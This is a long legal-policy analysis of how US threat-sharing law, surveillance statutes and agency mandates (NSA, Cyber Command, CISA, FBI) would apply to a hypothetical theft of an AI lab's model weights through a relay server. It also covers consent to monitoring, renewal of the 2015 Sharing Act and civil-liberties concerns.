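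Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove what it knows to be personal information about a specific individual if that information is not directly related to the threat. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software that removes the information automatically. The Congressional Research Service's briefing describes the duty more broadly, stating that companies must remove personal information. In the example intrusion, the company would normally remove the name of the contractor whose account the intruder used, since other defenders don't need it, but keep the address from which the intruder logged in. The briefing also reports that recent reviews by inspectors general found no sharing of personal information in violation of the Act.

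Companies may share directly with each other, but a company that shares electronically with the government must use a system at the Department of Homeland Security if it wants the protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has shared and for a regulated company's communications with its regulator. A lab that emailed an indicator directly to someone at the NSA would risk losing the protection. It could still report a crime to the FBI, because the Act does not restrict other lawful disclosures.

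The department automatically passes indicators to the other agencies listed in the U.S. Code: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA can therefore receive them as part of the Defense Department. The president may choose another agency to run a second entry point, but Congress excluded the Defense Department and the NSA from that role. These rules reflect the old unease about the strongest agencies by letting companies' reports reach the NSA only after a civilian department has collected them.

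The government also shares information with companies. The Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends indicators from a government server directly to participants' security equipment, and most of the indicators come from government agencies. The Congressional Research Service notes that an indicator can originate in a classified operation if the information itself is unclassified. The NSA's knowledge of a foreign service's tools could therefore reach a compute provider without anyone from the agency accessing the provider's network. The programme works best against attackers who reuse tools and servers. A foreign service making a special effort would rent a new relay, whose address would not be among the shared indicators.

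Several protections make sharing less risky for a company:

- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators, and help each other prevent or investigate a threat, without breaking competition law.
- **Public records.** Federal and state agencies must withhold shared indicators from people who request government records. Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
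- **Regulation.** Governments may not use an indicator to regulate or penalise the lawful activities of a company, although they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.
- **Limited government use.** Federal agencies may use indicators for cybersecurity, to deal with specific threats of death or of serious bodily or economic harm, to protect minors, and to prosecute offences such as computer fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

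All of this is voluntary. The government can neither require a company to share information nor make a contract depend on it, and a company that shares gains no right to receive anything in return.

### Distillation patterns and account details

Labs would like to warn each other about distillation. Whether the Act covers these warnings depends on how it defines a cybersecurity threat. The definition includes actions that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information, but excludes actions that "solely" violate consumer terms of service.

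A company might open an account under its own name, pay its bills and ask a model a million questions in order to train a competing model. It would break the lab's terms, but it would receive only the answers it paid for, and the weights would remain confidential. This is hard to describe as a threat, even if the exclusion for consumer terms does not apply because the customer is a business.

The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using fit the Act better. False identities, stolen payment details and the use of many accounts to get round a query limit all look like ways of defeating a security control, which would be more than a breach of terms. A lab could reasonably share the timing of the queries, the way the accounts rotate and the addresses they come from. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address artificial intelligence,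 so a lab that shares this information is relying on an interpretation of the Act's general wording.

The rules on sharing a suspect's identity are harder to apply. A company does not have to remove personal information, such as an email address or payment account, if it is directly related to the threat, but the information must still be necessary to describe something on the Act's list. A catch-all category covers any other attribute of a threat, but only if no other law prohibits its disclosure, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may tell the government about its customers. A company has a fair claim to protection if it shares a name that helps other defenders recognise the method, but not if it sends the authorities a full customer file in case it proves useful.

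Competition law adds another limit. The antitrust exemption does not allow competitors to exchange customer lists or organise a boycott. A shared list of suspicious accounts could resemble a customer list, and an agreement that every lab will refuse the same customers could resemble a boycott. Labs can reduce the risk by exchanging technical patterns and deciding separately whom to ban.

### Sharing bodies for AI companies

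Much of this exchange happens through industry groups. The Act's companion definition of an Information Sharing and Analysis Organization covers any formal or informal group that gathers and passes on information about the security of critical infrastructure. The Act also authorises any two companies to share directly, but a group has practical advantages because its members know each other, use an agreed format and have someone to answer messages at night.

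The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. Vulnerabilities and threats are close to the Act's categories. A finding that a model can help design a weapon usually doesn't fit them, so the Act's antitrust and lawsuit protections would not cover sharing it.

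The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. It could include compute providers and smaller labs that do not belong to the Forum. While the 2015 Sharing Act is in force, the centre would need no new legal authority to share indicators.

### Expiry and renewal

The Act first lapsed on 30 September 2025, when its term of almost ten years ended. The later extension, part of a spending law for the 2026 fiscal year, had a month left when *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further extension to 11 December. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post, counts two lapses as of 23 November, when the Act was in force with 18 days left.

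Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill would give the Act a longer renewal, through 2035. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). The section would also define AI and critical infrastructure, address the use of AI for cybersecurity, and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section. Banks and utilities are among the industries behind the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

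The obstacles are in the Senate and have little to do with network defence. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported on 9 October that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The defence bill has also been held up. On 14 July a motion to begin debate on it failed by 50 votes to 46, because it needed 60 in favour. MeriTalk reports that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, objected to the president's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall funding.

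The midterm elections have made the timetable harder to predict. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes Democrats preparing to control both chambers of the next Congress while Republicans hurry to pass their priorities. Negotiators were still working on a compromise bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If they do not finish by 11 December, or if they drop section 1706, the Act will lapse again without another stopgap.

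### What remains lawful after a lapse

A lapse in the Act would not make it illegal to defend a network. A company could still monitor under the Wiretap Act's provider exception or with consent, lock accounts, cut its own connections and report crimes. The U.S. Code's *Report on cybersecurity threats* and the sections printed with it preserve the lapsed Act's protections for authorised actions taken before the expiry date and for information obtained through them. Actions taken during the gap would not be protected unless Congress backdates the renewal.

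Without the Act, companies would mainly lose legal protections. Courts would no longer have to dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and sharing, state privacy laws would apply again in full, and new threat indicators would lose their special exemption from public-records requests. The antitrust exemption would also end, although the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the Act, that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break competition law.

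The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse" without the Act's explicit authorisations, which seems too strong, because security firms worked on their clients' networks with their consent before 2015 and could do so again. The Service also predicts that companies would share less information. This is easier to believe, because sharing mostly benefits others and a company's lawyers can always advise waiting. Homeland Security's sharing system would probably survive a lapse, since the department was building it under other powers before the Act, but it might have less information to pass on.

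A lab and its compute provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting consent to monitoring in writing. Written consent meets the 2015 Sharing Act's requirement while that Act is in force, and helps establish consent under the Wiretap Act when the Sharing Act is not in force. Their contract should not make either company's permission to monitor depend on the Sharing Act remaining in force.

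### The pending duty to report incidents

Sharing is voluntary, but reporting serious incidents will soon be compulsory for many companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required CISA to write the detailed rule. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the rule was under White House review on 1 October 2026 and was likely to take effect in early 2027. A covered company would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

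The rule will apply to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with exceptions for many small businesses. AI is not one of those sectors, but information technology is, so a large compute provider would probably be covered and a frontier lab might be, depending on the final text. CIRCIA's definitions in the U.S. Code exclude events that imminently threaten a system but do not actually jeopardise it. A lab would therefore not have to report a suspicious login that it blocked, but an intruder copying model weights would easily qualify as a reportable incident.

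The 72-hour reporting deadline is too long for the report to help stop a theft in progress. If the lab discovers the theft at 8 p.m. on Friday, its report is due at 8 p.m. on Monday, more than two days after even the slower transfer has finished. A lab that wants help on Friday evening has to ask for it then, well before the rule requires a report. The report can still help investigators, and it can help the next target if CISA passes the warning on.

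### The first hours of the example intrusion

Suppose a transfer from the lab's machines to an unfamiliar address starts at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the provider's equipment raises an alarm once 50 gigabytes have left. The next steps depend largely on whether the contract already contains the necessary consents.

| | 100 megabits a second | 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the alarm | 7:07 p.m. | 6:07 p.m. |
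| Copied if the provider cuts the connection 30 minutes later | 72.5 GB (7%) | 275 GB (28%) |
| Copied if it waits three hours for written consent | 185 GB (19%) | 1,000 GB (all) |

With a good contract, no step in those 30 minutes requires a judge or a government agency. The provider reads its own traffic counts and calls the lab. The lab checks whether anyone planned a transfer, traces the flow to the contractor's account and disables the account. The provider cuts the connection under the standing consent. A partial file will not run as the complete model, but it may reveal something about the design.

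Without that consent, the provider can still act on its own network, but its lawyers have to consider whose property it is protecting and what happens if the transfer is legitimate. On the faster connection, the thief has the whole model by 8:13 p.m., before the lawyers have finished discussing these questions.

If the intruder spent weeks inside the network beforehand, the lab could lawfully have monitored its own systems during that time, either under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 or with the contractor's consent. If the lab missed the signs, it was because it lacked staff, tools or attention.

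Stopping the transfer does not recover what has already reached the relay. The provider can see the relay's address and may send it to the American hosting company that owns the server. The Act protects the provider when it does so. The hosting company can then inspect its own machine and suspend the customer if its terms allow. It should preserve the files because they are evidence, and because deleting someone else's information could fall outside the Act's definition of a defensive measure.

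The hosting company may also do nothing, since the Act does not require it to act on a warning, and a small company may have no one reading its messages outside working hours. Neither the lab nor the provider is allowed to enter the server to take the weights back, even though they know where the file is.

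## What US agencies may do on private networks, and where their authority ends

Government agencies can do more about the relay server than the lab or its compute provider can, but the agency that probably knows the most about the attacker has some of the weakest legal powers on American networks.

To act on a private network, an agency needs a law or presidential order that gives it the task, and it must avoid methods that other laws forbid. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) seldom prevents an agency from acting. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, note that it does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. This exception does not itself authorise the activity, so an agency's lawyers still have to find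 that authority in another law or a presidential order.

### The NSA

The NSA's two jobs are foreign intelligence and the security of the government's most sensitive computers, and neither makes it responsible for defending a company's network.

Its intelligence powers come mainly from Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Under the order, the agency can break into a foreign service's server abroad without asking a judge. To collect communications inside the United States, it usually has to use FISA, which offers two main routes.

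The older route is an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The newer route, Section 702, dates from 2008 and requires no order for each target. Instead, the court approves certifications once a year that set the scope of collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that agencies can then require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of non-Americans believed to be abroad. In 2024 Congress extended this requirement to many companies that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications, such as data centre operators.

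Section 702 depends on where the target is, so if the NSA reasonably believes that a foreign officer abroad is using the relay, it may be able to make the hosting company hand over his communications even though the server is in the United States. But it cannot use Section 702 to tap a suspicious server just to learn who is behind it, and it may not knowingly collect messages whose sender and recipients are all in the United States. Section 702 authorizes the agency only to obtain copies of communications, not to block a transfer or lock an account.

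The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, also limits what agencies may do. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment does not cover a search abroad of property belonging to a foreigner with no substantial connection to the United States. The foreign officer in the example therefore has little basis for a Fourth Amendment claim, but the lab, the compute provider and the lab's American customers do have rights. If the government tapped the data centre's outgoing line, it would be searching their communications along with the thief's. Without consent, a warrant or a recognised exception such as an emergency, the tap could be challenged as unconstitutional even if Congress had authorised it.

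Some courts also apply the Fourth Amendment to later searches of collected messages. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter essay by Locke Step, describes a 2019 appeals court ruling that a search of the Section 702 database is a separate Fourth Amendment event. A federal judge in Brooklyn then ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one US resident's messages were unconstitutional, but she did not suppress the evidence.

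The NSA's security role gives it more direct influence over networks, but only over "national security systems". These are computers run by an agency or its contractor that handle classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. A lab that runs a model for the Pentagon on a classified network has to meet standards that the NSA helps to set. Those standards don't apply to the same weights on the lab's commercial servers, although either copy would be equally useful to a foreign intelligence service.

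### The 1984 directive and the reaction to it

The NSA's restriction to national security systems dates back to a dispute in the 1980s. In September 1984, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the NSA's director the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and computers. The director's responsibilities covered both classified and sensitive unclassified information. The directive also required the government to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private companies.

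In 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that defined "sensitive" information broadly, to include economic, financial and agricultural data. Officials visited commercial database companies to ask about foreigners' access to their services. Critics objected that an intelligence agency was gaining influence over information that had never been secret.

The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act that year. The Act gave the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the job of writing security standards for federal computers that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The NSA kept an advisory role. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with a directive that limited the NSA's management role to national security systems.

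The 1987 Act applied to federal computers, so it did not forbid the NSA from helping a company. But it put a civilian body in charge of setting the rules for ordinary systems, and AI security is still divided the same way. Guo and Tomlinson wrote their 2026 draft on AI data centres for the civilian standards institute, which can publish advice but has no authority to monitor networks.

### US Cyber Command

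Cyber Command's main statute is section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare military cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them to defend the United States. It expressly includes responses to malicious activity by a foreign power against a "United States person". That term covers American companies, so a foreign power's attack on an American AI lab can justify a military cyber operation.

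Section 394 does not restrict operations to foreign computers, but it also does not authorise any particular operation. The president, or someone to whom he has delegated the decision, must do that. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the first Trump administration delegated more authority to the secretary in 2018. According to Cooper and colleagues, a classified memorandum, NSPM-13, governs approvals for offensive operations, and the present administration reportedly plans to update it.

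Congress has been more specific about operations against foreign states. Section 1642 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) allows Cyber Command to disrupt attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The president and the secretary of defense must first determine that one of the four is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" against the American government or people. Cyber Command may then take proportional action "in foreign cyberspace".

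Congress chose that geographical limit deliberately. The Senate's original provision covered only Russia and authorised Cyber Command to conduct surveillance. A second Senate provision confined the action to foreign cyberspace. Negotiators added the other three countries, kept the geographical limit and removed the explicit surveillance authority. In 2022 Congress passed a similar provision for responding to campaigns by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure. It again allowed action only in foreign cyberspace.

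If one of the four named countries is behind the example intrusion, Cyber Command might therefore get permission to disrupt the computer abroad that finally receives the weights. Neither provision would help it act against the relay one step earlier. A single theft might also not count as a "systematic" campaign, though the government could treat it as part of a longer series.

### The disputed reach of the Posse Comitatus Act

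The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Congressional Research Service lists the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force as the services the Act restricts, and Cyber Command draws its military personnel from them. The dispute is whether defending a private network against a foreign state counts as executing the law.

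The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* describes three tests courts use to decide whether the Act was violated. They ask whether civilian officials made direct active use of military investigators, whether the military's role pervaded the civilian operation, and whether the military exercised regulatory or compulsory power over citizens. Suppose a compute provider asks a Cyber Command team to read its logs, and the team suggests which account to close. The team is compelling nobody, and if its aim is to stop a foreign intelligence service rather than build a prosecution, it has a good argument under all three tests. Its legal position would be much weaker if it searched the relay for evidence on the FBI's behalf or ordered the hosting company to shut the relay down.

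Military writers disagree about how to respond to this uncertainty. *U.S. Military and Civil Infrastructure Protection* encourages commanders to use their existing discretion to help civilian police protect information infrastructure. *DOD Computer Network Operations* treats the Posse Comitatus Act as a real barrier and recommends that Congress amend or repeal it. Hosler, in an Air Force student paper, prefers to invoke the Insurrection Act of 1807, which lets the president use troops against rebellion and serious obstruction of the law, but that law is poorly suited to the quiet theft of a file.

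The Congressional Research Service counts only a handful of known prosecutions under the Posse Comitatus Act and says that compliance ordinarily comes from the military's own restraint. In practice, then, the limit may depend on how cautious military lawyers are. The Act does not cover National Guard units under their governors' orders. Lawfare warns that governors, under pressure from the White House, could use Guard cyber units to monitor domestic networks. A lab could also seek help from these units, but they would still need authority under state law and would have to obey the privacy statutes.

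### CISA

CISA can do little on a private network without the owner's agreement. The Homeland Security Act directs it to share warnings, assess weaknesses and help respond to incidents on request. CISA can give civilian federal agencies binding orders about their own systems, but a private lab can ignore its advice.

Congress gave CISA a narrow subpoena power in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The agency looks for exposed machines on the internet and sometimes cannot tell who owns one it finds. If the machine has a specific vulnerability that CISA has reason to believe relates to critical infrastructure, the agency may require the internet provider to identify the customer. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices or systems, and cannot cover home computers or personal phones. It can ask only for basic details such as a name and address. Once CISA has those details, it has seven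 days to notify the owner.

This subpoena exists to warn potential victims, so CISA could not use it to find out who rented the relay. Once the incident-reporting rule under CIRCIA takes effect, CISA will also be able to subpoena a covered company that fails to report an incident and then fails to answer a request for information within 72 hours. That subpoena would help CISA learn about an attack afterwards, but neither power lets it inspect a network or stop a transfer.

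### The FBI

The FBI has the broadest powers of the four agencies on an American network. It handles both crime and counterintelligence, so it can choose between two sets of legal tools.

Investigators can usually act fastest with the owner's consent. The lab can let agents copy its logs and inspect its own machines. Since 2001 the Wiretap Act has also allowed investigators to read an intruder's traffic if the computer's owner authorises it, the contents are likely to be relevant, and the investigators collect only communications to or from the intruder.

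The "computer trespasser" exception suits the lab's network better than the relay, which the intruder rents from a hosting company. The statute's definition of a trespasser excludes anyone the owner knows has a contract for access, and the intruder is the hosting company's paying customer. A false name or stolen payment card would weaken his claim to be a customer, but a cautious hosting company would still ask for a court order. Without consent, the legal process the FBI needs depends on the kind of information it seeks.

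| What the FBI wants from the hosting company | What it ordinarily needs |
|---|---|
| Preservation of existing files and records | A written request, with no judge |
| The customer's name, payment details and login times | A subpoena |
| A live record of the addresses the server communicates with | A court order, on a certificate that the information is relevant to an investigation |
| The files on the server | A search warrant, on probable cause of a crime |
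| The contents of messages in transit | A wiretap order or a FISA order |

The live record of addresses is especially useful because it can begin before a judge approves it. During an ongoing attack on a computer, or an immediate threat to a national security interest, the FBI can start recording on the authority of a senior Justice Department official. The FBI must then get a court order within 48 hours or stop. The record would show where the relay was sending the stolen data, but not the data itself.

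None of the legal process in the table requires the hosting company to stop the transfer. A warrant to enter or seize the machine is a more drastic step.

### Servers rented inside the United States

In March 2021 General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that foreign hackers were exploiting these divisions. He said his powers were "rightly outside of the country", and that adversaries knew this and used American infrastructure, which left "a blind spot". The hearing followed the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers entered government and company networks through corrupted software updates. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* reports that private companies, not the government, revealed the hacking.

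The SolarWinds hackers leased servers from Amazon Web Services, much as the intruder in the example rents the relay. Zetter explains in *Mind the Gap* that when the NSA followed foreign traffic to an American server, it had to hand the matter to the FBI or CISA.

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, gave Zetter the most exact account of the gap, which officials had described vaguely. In his hypothetical example, the agency sees a large flow of data from an American computer to one in Europe, and another from there to St Petersburg. It suspects theft by a foreign power but cannot prove it. FISA lets the government begin emergency surveillance for up to seven days without a court order, but only with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Gerstell said investigators rarely have this for a rented server, because they may not know who is renting it.

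He proposed a limited exception that would let investigators examine a single American internet address for up to 72 hours without a warrant, only to learn whether a foreign adversary was using it for cyberattacks. They would have to delete the data after a set time. The FBI or the Department of Homeland Security could do this instead of the NSA. An expert on the FISA court, whom Zetter does not name, called the proposal a way around the probable-cause safeguard. Senator Ron Wyden doubted that there was a gap, given the FBI's existing emergency powers.

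Gerstell was right about FISA, but the problem he identified matters less once a victim has noticed the theft. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause of a crime, whoever committed it. In the example, the lab's logs show a hijacked account sending the weights to the relay, which is good evidence of a crime even if nobody can yet attribute it to a country. The problem is most serious when the NSA sees something suspicious from abroad and no American company has raised an alarm. That may be common, since skilled intrusions can go undetected for a long time, but a lab can make it less common by monitoring its own outgoing traffic.

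### Section 702 and identity checks since 2021

Nakasone did not ask for domestic powers for either of his organisations; SC Magazine's *Should NSA monitor your networks?* quotes him as "not seeking legal authorities". Congress has not given the NSA a general power to monitor private American networks.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Collection continues because the surveillance court had approved the year's certifications in March, and the law lets them run their full term. Companies must still hand over material, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026), although some lawmakers feared that a company might stop while it challenged the law in court. *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, says the existing orders last until 17 March 2027. It also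 reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

The House voted 235 to 191 in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but in June the Senate refused by 52 votes to 47 to take up the bill. Some supporters now want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not decided whether to do so as of 18 November. The House version of the defence bill also contains the long renewal of the 2015 Sharing Act, so a fight over surveillance powers could delay renewal of the law that protects companies when they monitor their own networks.

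If Section 702 collection did end in March, a compute provider might receive fewer warnings about foreign hackers. It would not lose any government defense of its network, because Section 702 never authorized the NSA to provide that.

Identity checks on cloud customers would make it harder for foreign attackers to rent American servers. Just before leaving office in January 2021, President Trump signed an order that called for cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told Zetter that this would solve the problem without new surveillance. Attackers would have to use foreign servers, which the NSA can hack without going through the FISA process.

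In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring hosting companies to check customers' identities and report when some foreign customers train large AI models, but no final rule is publicly known. A hosting company that rents out a server therefore still has no general federal duty to establish who is behind the account.

Zetter reports complaints that the checks would burden small providers most, and notes that attackers could hijack servers belonging to customers who had already passed. Some attackers would also pass by using stolen identity documents. Still, the checks would make each new relay harder for a foreign intelligence service to set up, and would give investigators better records to follow. They are a more modest response to the gap than Gerstell's exception because they require no government monitoring of traffic.

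### The civil-liberties case for the limits

Civil-liberties groups defend these limits largely because of how agencies have used their access in the past. From 1945 to 1975, in a programme called Shamrock, the NSA and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from American cable companies without warrants or the senders' knowledge. The companies cooperated voluntarily. Congress passed FISA in 1978, partly in response.

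The record under Section 702 is also poor. The FBI improperly searched the data more than 278,000 times, according to a 2022 surveillance court opinion cited by Locke Step. The subjects included people arrested during protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center, urged Congress to keep the renewal out of must-pass bills. They want a warrant requirement for access to Americans' messages in the database. In a separate letter, 80 groups asked Democratic leaders to curb surveillance outside FISA as well, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

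FBI director Kash Patel says the bureau's searches are now more than 99 percent compliant. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, disputes the significance of that figure. It cites press reports of an undisclosed court ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. Unlogged searches cannot be counted in the compliance rate. Because the ruling is still secret, outsiders cannot tell how many searches are missing.

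Standing access to an AI lab's network would be especially revealing because the lab's serving systems hold what customers type, which can include medical worries, legal problems and unpublished work. Monitoring for stolen weights might begin with traffic volumes alone, but once the equipment was in place, officials would have an obvious reason to ask for the contents. Mistakes would also matter, and Alperovitch asked what would happen if a suspicious server turned out to belong to a presidential campaign.

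Protect Democracy's *The Dangers of Military Intervention in Civilian Law Enforcement* (2026) argues that keeping soldiers out of policing has protected military readiness and morale as well as democracy. Most of that argument concerns troops on the streets. It also applies when Cyber Command gives orders to a private company, but much less when a company asks the command's specialists to examine malware.

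Supporters of wider powers can answer that most of the abuses involved searching large stores of collected messages, while Gerstell wanted a brief look at one address. His time limit and deletion rule meet part of the objection. But they depend on agencies following the rules for data they already hold, which is where the record gives critics the most reason for doubt. The case against an open-ended NSA role on private networks is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against a short, logged FBI inspection of a server that a victim has identified. Existing law already permits most of that inspection with a court order.

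### Staff, speed and trust

The SolarWinds campaign weakens the claim that wider legal powers would have stopped the attackers. The government also missed them in the nine federal agencies they breached, where, as Wyden told Zetter, it "had full legal authority to monitor every bit of activity". The NSA did not run the civilian agencies' defences, so it might still have caught the attackers on private networks. But the campaign does show that legal authority to monitor a network is of little use without someone who knows what to look for.

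Cooper and colleagues report that the Trump administration cut CISA's workforce by about a third. They also count roughly $1.2 billion in cuts to civilian cyber defence, alongside $1 billion of new money for offensive operations. American Security Project wants Congress to increase CISA's funding and staff so that the agency can take responsibility for AI data centres.

The military has shortages too. Cyber Command's main operational force reached full capacity in 2018, with 133 teams and more than 6,200 people. The Congressional Research Service reports that a commission sponsored by two Washington research organisations found the force's structure "insufficient" in June 2026. The commission's purpose was to advise on how to create a separate cyber service, so its members were unlikely to endorse the existing structure. But even if that structure were adequate, Cyber Command would have few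 teams to spare for private data centres while it was also fighting foreign hackers abroad.

Legal review is part of what slows agencies down. An FBI agent must get an ordinary FISA application past a supervisor and the bureau's lawyers before it goes to the court, whose own advisers then review it. Zetter's expert agreed that the process is fairly slow and said that reforms had deliberately slowed it further. The emergency powers remove the wait for a judge, but officials still have to find "the right people to sign off". An on-call lawyer and a rehearsed procedure would save hours without changing the statutes.

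Companies' trust in the government affects how early the process starts. Nakasone told the senators that legal barriers and disincentives kept companies from sharing information with the government. The 2015 Sharing Act had already removed many of the barriers, so by 2021 the disincentives were probably the larger obstacle. A lab may delay calling the FBI because it worries about publicity, lawsuits or a regulator's questions, and a fast surveillance court doesn't help during that delay.

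Once a victim has noticed an attack, staff, speed and trust therefore seem to limit the government more than statutes do. Statutes matter more before anyone has noticed, when the NSA may have the only clue and the NSA and FBI may both be unable to justify looking inside the American server.

### The relay server on Friday evening

Suppose the compute provider cuts off the slower transfer at 7:37 p.m., with 72.5 gigabytes already taken, and the lab immediately calls the FBI and CISA and gives them the relay's address.

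| Agency | What it may do about the relay | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Watch the foreign service's computers abroad, and share its knowledge with the FBI | Tap the relay to find out who is using it |
| Cyber Command | Prepare an operation against computers abroad and seek approval for it | Rely on the 2018 or 2022 provisions to act inside the United States |
| CISA | Advise the lab and warn the hosting company | Make the hosting company answer or act |
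| FBI | Have the hosting company preserve files, record traffic addresses in an emergency, and apply for a warrant | Search the files without consent, a warrant or a recognised exception |

The FBI is the agency to call first. By 8 p.m. it could have sent the hosting company a preservation request and started looking for a Justice Department official to approve the traffic record. A federal judge can issue a search warrant by telephone, but the agents still have to write down what they know and why it amounts to a crime. Good logs from the lab would make that much quicker. The NSA can help at this stage, since Executive Order 12333 allows it to lend technical knowledge and expert staff to other agencies. It may recognise the address the relay is sending data to, and once the trail leaves the country, the NSA can follow it under its own powers.

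The investigators could save the data if the intruder's relay server waits for the complete file before sending anything, because the fragment may still be on it when the warrant is issued. If the server forwards data as it arrives, almost all of the 72.5 gigabytes will already be abroad by 7:37 p.m., and the investigators can only trace them.

A preservation request obliges the hosting company to keep the data it has. The company could comply by making a copy and leaving the customer's machine running, so the server could still forward the fragment in the meantime. The quickest lawful way to keep the data in the country is for the hosting company to disconnect its customer, but none of the four agencies has an ordinary power to compel it to do that the same evening without going to court.

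## Inviting government help

The lab can let the FBI search its own machines without waiting for a judge. The Fourth Amendment allows a search if the owner freely consents, and the Wiretap Act allows interception if one party to the communication agrees. CISA may work on a private network only at the owner's request, so asking for its help removes the main limit on what it can do. The lab cannot let investigators into the relay server, because that belongs to the hosting company.

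A lab cannot consent to government help on behalf of its compute provider, other tenants or its customers. Permission to copy files does not allow government agents to change or delete anything. Even with the lab's consent, the agency needs a mandate and people to do the work.

### Whose consent counts on a network

People can consent to monitoring without signing anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, an archived guide that covers cases up to 2008, recommends a login banner, a notice that use of the network counts as consent to monitoring. A user who sees the notice and keeps using the network has consented. Merely knowing that monitoring is technically possible is not consent. The banner's wording also sets the scope of the consent, so a lab that may want the FBI on its network should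 have the banner mention disclosure to the government.

The lab may also be a party to the intruder's own messages. In a 1978 case close to the example intrusion, someone used a supervisor's hijacked account to enter a computer that a company leased and maintained, and an appeals court suggested that the company was in effect a party. However, the decision did not depend on that remark, and the Justice Department advises caution because a hacker may pass through several machines on the way to the real target.

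Only the company can use the provider exception, which lets it intercept traffic to protect its own property. Once the FBI has asked for the monitoring, the company's analysts may count as the government's agents. In one Illinois case, police investigating a kidnapping asked a telephone company to intercept calls. A federal court held that the police had to follow the Wiretap Act's procedure for a court order, even if the company could have intercepted the calls on its own initiative. The compute provider's engineer could therefore capture the intruder's traffic lawfully at 7:15 p.m. but need a different legal basis at 9 p.m., after an FBI agent has asked her to continue.

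The computer trespasser exception exists partly to solve this problem, because it also covers a private party working at the FBI's direction. The computer's "owner or operator" must give permission. In a rented data centre, that could be the lab or the provider, so both should sign. The statute doesn't require written permission, but the Justice Department recommends it.

The exception covers only the intruder's traffic, but investigators can read everything on the network if every legitimate user has consented through a banner. This works well on a training cluster whose only users are staff and contractors, but badly on serving systems, which carry many customers' messages.

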